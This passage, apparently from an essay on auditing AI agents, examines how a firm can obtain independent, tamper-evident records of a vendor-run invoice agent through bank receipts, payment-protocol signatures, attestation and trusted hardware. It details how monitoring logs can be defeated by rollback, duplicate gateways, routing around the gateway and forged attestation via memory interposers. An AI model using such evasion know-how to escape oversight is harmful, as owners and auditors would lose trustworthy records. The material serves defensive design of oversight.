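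- A log can return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and each of the ten passes every check. The owner can search the whole log or have services submit each receipt to several logs, and both cost more.
- Nobody used the protocol in May 2026. Figuera writes that services had no reason to, without a legal duty, commercial pressure or demand from users.

The receipt's fingerprint of the request doesn't reveal the payee or the amount to a firm that never saw the request. For payments, the bank should put both in the optional fields.

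### Receipts from the operator's own proxy

Many products already issue signed receipts for agent actions, but a different party signs them. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines receipts that a proxy between the agent and its tools signs whenever it allows or refuses a call. Farley objects to central logs because a malicious operator "can silently alter or omit log entries". But the operator usually runs the proxy and holds its key, so the vendor could sign a receipt for a decision that its gateway never made, or issue none for record 7.

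These receipts still cover blocked calls, which only the gateway can record because they never reach the bank. An owner would need the proxy's receipts to find out how often forged invoices fooled the model, and the bank's to find out what the agent paid. Farley's format also has an optional fingerprint that lets two independent checkers refer to the same action. It covers the agent, the type of action, the required permissions and the time, but not the payee or the amount, so two records could share a fingerprint and still list different payees or amounts.

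Figuera compared seven such systems with Sello and concluded that the called service does not sign in any of them. This seems slightly harsh on Signet, since Figuera also writes that a tool server can sign its responses there with its own key. However, Signet has no public log, so it depends on someone passing the receipts to the owner.

### Do large services issue such receipts now?

Payment protocols for agents come closest to requiring a second, independently written record. The strongest rules are in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which covers purchases that an agent makes for a person. The merchant must return a receipt once it has accepted or rejected the order. The merchant's payment processor must return a signed receipt to both the agent and the credential provider, the party that supplies the card or account details. If the credential provider is the firm's bank, a signed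 copy reaches a party that the agent's operator doesn't control.

AP2 also has the user sign a "mandate" for the purchase or for its limits, and each receipt contains a fingerprint of the corresponding mandate. An arbitrator could check the approval and the payment together, which a bank statement alone doesn't allow. But the specification lets one company play several or all of the roles, and it leaves open how long anyone must keep the receipts and how to retrieve them. The protocol moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April. In late July, Lumar (2026), a software vendor that tracks such protocols, listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified production use by third parties.

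x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension to the x402 protocol, which software uses to pay for web services. The server signs an offer stating its price and, after payment, a receipt. The receipt contains the web address, the payer, the payment network and the time, but the amount appears only in the offer, so a client has to keep both. The server sends them to the client, which for a hosted agent is the operator's software. Because the server signs receipts, the operator can't forge one, but it can discard one that is inconvenient.

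The Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and Tempo according to Stripe's *MPP*, also returns receipts. According to MPP's *Receipts*, these are optional, and they have no signature field, so anyone could forge one. But the receipt's reference number leads to the payment network's own record, which is the useful evidence.

None of the three protocols encrypts a receipt to the owner or publishes it where the owner can find it without the operator's help. A firm that wants either today would have to arrange it with its bank by contract, or use the bank's ordinary statements and notifications, which are nearly as good for payments.

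### Getting evidence from a service that won't sign

The client in an ordinary encrypted web connection cannot prove to outsiders what the server sent, because client and server share the keys, as with a MAC. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes *web proofs*, which provide such proof without any change to the server. The client and a notary jointly run the client's side of the connection, so that neither can complete it alone, but only the client sees the readable text. The notary then signs a commitment to the whole exchange. The client can later show selected parts to someone else, who checks them against the notary's signature.

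The firm could use this to show the arbitrator the 48,000-euro line in its online bank account while hiding the rest of the statement. It is less useful for supervising the vendor's agent, because the vendor's software would be the client, and the vendor would connect without the notary when making a payment it wanted to hide. The arbitrator also has to trust the notary not to help the client forge an exchange.

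### Choosing the second writer

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading an auditor's independence on the three points in its title and publishing the grades with every opinion. "Substrate" means the underlying technology, such as the model family. Two agents that run on the same model and confirm each other count as one opinion, and an audit of self-reported logs is "a narrative, not evidence". The firm should ask the same questions about a second writer: who pays it, whose systems it runs on, and whether it saw the event itself or copied the vendor's account.

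| Second writer | What it sees | Independent of the vendor? | Added privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's bank | Payee's account, amount, time, the login used | Yes | Almost none, since it keeps these records anyway |
| Mail gateway | Senders, recipients, attachments | If the firm or another company runs it | A further record of who wrote to whom, and possibly the content |
| Model provider | Everything in the prompts, and the model's replies | Usually, but not if it also hosts the agent | The full text of invoices and messages stays on file longer |
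| Authorization server | Who was granted which permission, and when | Only if the vendor doesn't run it | A list of who approved what |
| Public log with encrypted receipts | Which service signed, when, and for which token | Yes, if independent witnesses check it | Anyone can count the receipts for a token |

The bank is the best of these for payments. It sees the money move, already keeps the records, and gains nothing from the dispute unless it made the mistake itself.

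The authorization server is the natural place to keep a second record of approvals, but this has a problem that the table doesn't show. If the firm runs the server, the vendor has reason to distrust it, since the firm could delete a genuine approval and demand its 48,000 euros back. The arbitrator would then have two logs, each kept by an interested party. It would help if a third company ran the server, or if the finance manager signed each approval and the vendor kept a copy.

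Zhao and colleagues, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, accept a gateway that another team in the same company runs. This is reasonable for an internal audit but would persuade a supplier much less, since both teams report to the same management.

A model provider also may not be independent of the vendor. Anthropic's hosted agents use Anthropic's models, harness and log, so the provider's copy of the model calls would come from the company the customer wants to check. When the vendor is a separate company, the provider's copy is better evidence, though the vendor still pays the provider and can replace it.

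Keeping a second record can conflict with privacy. A firm may ask the model provider to delete prompts at once because invoices contain personal data, but this also removes the only outside copy of what the model saw. With Sello, outsiders can't read the receipts, but they can see that a certain bank signed ten receipts for the same token in March. The vendor's agent holds the token, so the vendor can find them all. *Who Audits Whom* suggests making records tamper-evident only when a conclusion depends on them. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for each class of consequential action, comparing the two records routinely, and having the second writer keep only the fields needed for the comparison. For the invoice agent, these are the account number, the amount, the time, the reference number and the login. The bank doesn't need the invoice, and the mail gateway can keep an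 attachment's fingerprint instead of the attachment.

Comparing the two records regularly matters as much as who writes the second one. If the firm checks its bank statement against the log every evening, it finds the unapproved payment the next day, when the bank may still be able to recall it and the vendor's engineers still remember what happened.

Paying, emailing and buying all involve another party that can keep its own record, but some actions don't. If the vendor's agent or one of the vendor's engineers copies the firm's supplier list to another folder on the vendor's own server, no bank, mail gateway or other outside party is involved. The model provider sees only what the vendor sends it. Any evidence of the copying has to come from the vendor's machine.

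## Can trusted hardware take the operator out of the trusted parties?

An engineer at the vendor can copy the supplier list unnoticed because whoever administers an ordinary server can read and change everything on it. Some processors can limit this access with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of the computer that the processor isolates and whose memory it encrypts, so that even the administrator can't look inside. Intel's older version, SGX, protects part of a single program, and that part is called an *enclave*. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's newer TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run inside with few changes. Intel will drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids server chips and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

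### How a processor proves what it runs

The firm can't see into the vendor's server, so it needs evidence that the right program is running there. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's chips supply this evidence through *remote attestation*. A small security processor on the chip holds the keys and keeps them from the *hypervisor*, the software the vendor uses to start and stop virtual machines.

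Suppose the vendor runs its gateway, with the log, in such a machine. Before the firm hands over the agent's bank login, the following happens:

1. The security processor fingerprints the program while it loads. For each page of memory it computes dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ). The last value is the *measurement*, and like the head of a hash chain it changes if a single byte does.
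2. The gateway starts and creates a key pair, whose private key stays in the encrypted memory.
3. The firm sends a nonce.
4. The gateway requests a report, which the security processor signs with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip:

   report = Sign(sk_chip, [measurement, H(pk_gateway, nonce), chip identifier, firmware versions, settings])

5. The firm checks the signature against AMD's certificates, the nonce, the firmware versions and the settings. Debugging must be off, for example.
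6. It compares the measurement with the one it expects.
7. If everything matches, it encrypts the bank login with pk_gateway and sends it.

The sixth step is usually the weak one. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does, so a gateway with a back door can have a valid one. Somebody has to read the source code, compile it and get the same measurement. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can repeat such builds, notes that most users lack the skill to do this, but that not every user has to. The firm could rely on an auditor it trusts, who would have to repeat the work for every update.

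The measurement also covers only what the machine loads at launch. If the gateway later reads its list of known suppliers from the vendor's disk, the vendor can edit the list without changing the measurement. The gateway should therefore accept only lists that the firm has signed.

### What the vendor can no longer do

The seals described earlier failed against the vendor because it held the keys. With trusted hardware, the gateway signs each log record with a key that only the measured program can use, so the vendor can't rewrite record 7 and sign the result. The vendor also can't compute a false approval with the finance manager's secret key, provided that the manager's software gave the key directly to the attested gateway. The scheme that destroys each key after use becomes more convincing too, because an auditor can check that the program keeps no copy.

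The manager's click also becomes somewhat better evidence if the browser's encrypted connection ends inside the gateway instead of at the vendor's web server. The log then shows that somebody logged in as the manager. But if the vendor can reset the manager's password, it could have been the vendor who logged in, so a signature from the manager's own device is still better evidence.

Several researchers have built versions of this for agents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) puts a developer's private agent inside a wrapper that handles all inputs, outputs and tool calls, and returns each answer with a fresh report covering a fingerprint of the question and the answer. A user learns that the published safety check ran, but not that it caught everything. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes Omega, which checks each tool call against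 a policy inside a TEE before the call proceeds.

### What the vendor can still do

Asad and colleagues state that SEV-SNP doesn't guarantee availability, because nobody can enforce it against a vendor who can switch the machine off.

The vendor can also hold back traffic, because every message to or from the gateway passes through its equipment. It can't read or alter messages that the gateway encrypts, but it can delay an approval or keep the evening's head from reaching the notary.

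The vendor can route the agent around the gateway, which would then accurately log nine payments but miss any that bypassed it. Step 7 addresses this. If the firm gives the agent's bank login only to the attested gateway, no other program at the vendor can use it to pay.

The vendor can also start the same gateway twice. Both copies would pass attestation and keep separate logs. Harnik, Ta-Shma and Tsfadia (2018), in *It Takes Two to #MeToo*, call such copies "shadow agents". Their system lets an enclave work only while it holds a lease from a minimum number of administrators. For the invoice gateway, the firm could issue the lease.

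### Restoring an old state

The remaining trick is the most useful to a vendor that wants to hide a bad log record. A confidential virtual machine protects data in memory, but the log has to survive a restart, so the gateway stores it encrypted on the vendor's disk. The vendor copies the disk on the morning of the payment, when the log has six records. In the evening, after record 7 is written, the vendor shuts the machine down, restores the old copy and restarts the machine.

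The gateway decrypts the old copy without error because every tag on it is genuine. Attestation doesn't help, since the program hasn't changed. The gateway then logs the next payment as the new record 7. A plain hash chain also missed this kind of deletion from the end of the log, and here the vendor needs no key to do it. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) names audit logs as a case in which such a *rollback* defeats non-repudiation. The rollback also restores old permissions. An approval that the gateway had marked as used would be unused again, and the agent might pay the same invoice twice.

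The usual defense is a *monotonic counter*, a number that can only go up. The gateway raises it with each record and writes the new value into the log. After a restart, it continues only if

counter value in the log = value of the counter itself

The restored log contains 6 and the counter stands at 7, so the gateway refuses to start.

The difficulty is where to keep the counter. Some SGX processors had one, but Sommer and colleagues report that each step took 60 to 250 milliseconds and that the counters could wear out within days. Neither problem would matter for an agent with ten invoices a month. But the newer confidential virtual machines have no such counter, and one inside the vendor's computer may not be safe from the vendor. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that, on consumer PCs, researchers at the Technical University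 of Berlin reset or faked the counter of failed PIN attempts that protects an encrypted disk. On some machines they only had to copy a memory chip's contents and write them back later.

Sommer and colleagues therefore move the counter to an outside service, which checks the gateway's attestation first so that nobody can attach the counter to a different program. Updating the counter at every write limits a rollback to one write. Grouping the updates is faster, but then a rollback can undo everything since the last group. In their tests the interval between updates ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds. For the invoice agent, the firm could run the counter itself, or keep the latest head and reject a gateway that doesn't have it.

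Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007) proposed *attested append-only memory*, a small trusted component that provides little more than a log. Other software can add entries but can't change earlier ones, so the computer can't give different readers different versions of the log. They were mainly interested in groups of computers that must agree even though some of them send false information. According to Zhang, the component lets such a group tolerate about half of its members being faulty, compared with the classical limit of a third, but the system runs about 4% slower. A vendor with this component could not keep two versions of record 7, as long as the component retains its contents when the power goes off.

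A third approach is to keep copies of the ledger on several machines under different control, so that restoring an old copy on one of them doesn't roll back the ledger. Harnik and colleagues at IBM built a prototype of this for a service that stores complaints of sexual harassment and reveals one only when a second person accuses the same perpetrator. An administrator who could restore last month's state could erase a complaint filed since then. The prototype's enclaves therefore keep the data in a shared ledger, which stays intact unless the attacker controls a set number of the administrators.

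Similar services are in commercial use. Secret is a blockchain that runs programs on confidential data. The computers that maintain it share one master key, which each keeps in an SGX enclave, so no participant is supposed to be able to read the data. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. Both have operators whom users don't want to trust, and both turned out to be vulnerable to those operators.

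### Physical attacks on server processors

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attacks exploit a weakness that Intel and AMD accepted to protect large amounts of memory quickly. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same text, so somebody who watches the traffic can learn which encrypted text corresponds to which data. The processor also doesn't detect when somebody replaces new encrypted text with old.

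| Attack | Cost of the equipment | What an attacker with access to the machine obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Secrets from SGX, including the keys that sign attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Less than $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers; on SGX, the power to change it |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server, and signing keys from a program on AMD's SEV-SNP |

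(The first price comes from The Hacker News (2025).) The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. With a stolen key, the researchers could sign a report for any program on any computer, even one without a TEE. They showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. They also took the private key of an enclave on the Secret network, which gave them the network's master key.

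The vendor could do the same by extracting a key from a server in its own office, running an altered gateway on an ordinary machine and signing a report with the measurement of the genuine gateway. The firm's seven steps would all succeed, and the firm would send the bank login. The vendor could then write whatever it wanted in the log. This would cost less than $1,000, and the dispute is over 48,000 euros. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which would be an obstacle for a burglar, but the vendor already has it.

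The manufacturers didn't dispute the findings. Intel replied that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that customers should understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on. It suggested a stronger integrity mode on newer chips as partial protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail didn't change Intel's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes, likewise because physical attacks are out of scope. These responses are consistent with the companies' earlier statements, but they conflict with the hope of not having to trust the operator.

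The situation has since worsened in some respects. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a $159 interposer that drops selected memory writes, so the processor keeps using old data, as it would after an old disk was restored. On Intel's TDX, the attack gave a machine with a back door the measurement of a legitimate one, and the processor signed a valid report. TDX's stronger integrity mode doesn't prevent this. Also in September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge reports.

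### Who should hold the machine?

Most changes in practice since 2025 concern where the machine is. An attestation report identifies the program that is running but not whose building it is running in. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization housing a server sign a certificate for the chip's unique identifier. The firm then compares the certified identifier with the one in the report, which takes about five milliseconds. A key stolen from the vendor's office would fail this check because it belongs to a chip the organization never certified. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and the Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations.

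A certificate from the vendor would be worthless here because it would only confirm that the vendor has the machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a large cloud company, whose data centers are hard for outsiders to enter. The vendor would then rent a confidential virtual machine and control neither the memory modules nor the hypervisor. I think this is the most sensible arrangement for the invoice firm, although a technician with access to the racks could still install an interposer, and a government could compel the company to allow it. It also does less for a customer of Amazon's complete agent package, because Amazon is both the vendor and the owner of the data center.

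The owner could also run the agent on their own machine. Zhang starts from this arrangement in *Right to History* and claims that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. Zhang's program PunkGo treats the agent as untrusted and a small core, the *kernel*, as trusted. Agents submit each action to the kernel, which checks the agent's permissions, calculates how much of the agent's budget the action will use and reserves that amount. The kernel then checks the form of the data, deducts from the budget, adds a record to a Merkle log and returns a receipt.

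If a rule requires approval, the kernel stops at the first step, logs the request and waits for a person. A refusal costs the agent 20% of the price, so it can't flood the owner with requests for free.

Zhang measured about 400 actions per second and about three milliseconds of processing per approval, not counting the person's thinking time. When Zhang changed a record directly in the database, its fingerprint no longer matched the tree. In another test, the kernel recorded all 15 permitted actions and refused five forbidden ones, which by design it did not log. A test with 100,000 records was impractical because the program reloads the whole tree for every new record.

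The kernel records what the agent reports but doesn't carry out actions itself, so somebody else has to make sure that the agent can't act without reporting. The owner now has full control of the computer and can rebuild the log, so the log wouldn't persuade a supplier in a dispute with the firm. Zhang lists a TEE as future work. A TEE would help against the firm's administrators, but the firm could open the case and insert an interposer as easily as the vendor could.

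### Who is still trusted

Trusted hardware reduces the number of parties a firm must trust, but not to zero. The firm must always trust the chip maker's manufacturing, its firmware and the secrecy of its root keys. It must also trust the measured code and whoever checked it. The remaining trusted party depends on where the machine is located.

| Where the gateway runs | Whom the firm trusts not to falsify the log |
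|---|---|
| Ordinary server at the vendor | The vendor |
| TEE at the vendor | The chip maker, the authors and checkers of the code, and the vendor, which has the machine |
| TEE at a neutral cloud company | The chip maker, the authors and checkers of the code, and the cloud company |
| The firm's own computer | Itself; the vendor or a supplier would have to trust the firm |

The second row is still an improvement on the first. An employee can no longer change a record in a few seconds from a desk, and a company that wants to cheat has to buy equipment and find someone willing to use it, which adds witnesses. But the protection is much weaker than the phrase "the operator can't see or change anything" suggests.

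Harnik and colleagues recommend adding enclaves while keeping the older controls, so that a broken enclave leaves a system no worse off than it was without one. The firm would therefore continue to have heads deposited with the notary and to compare the log with the bank statement.
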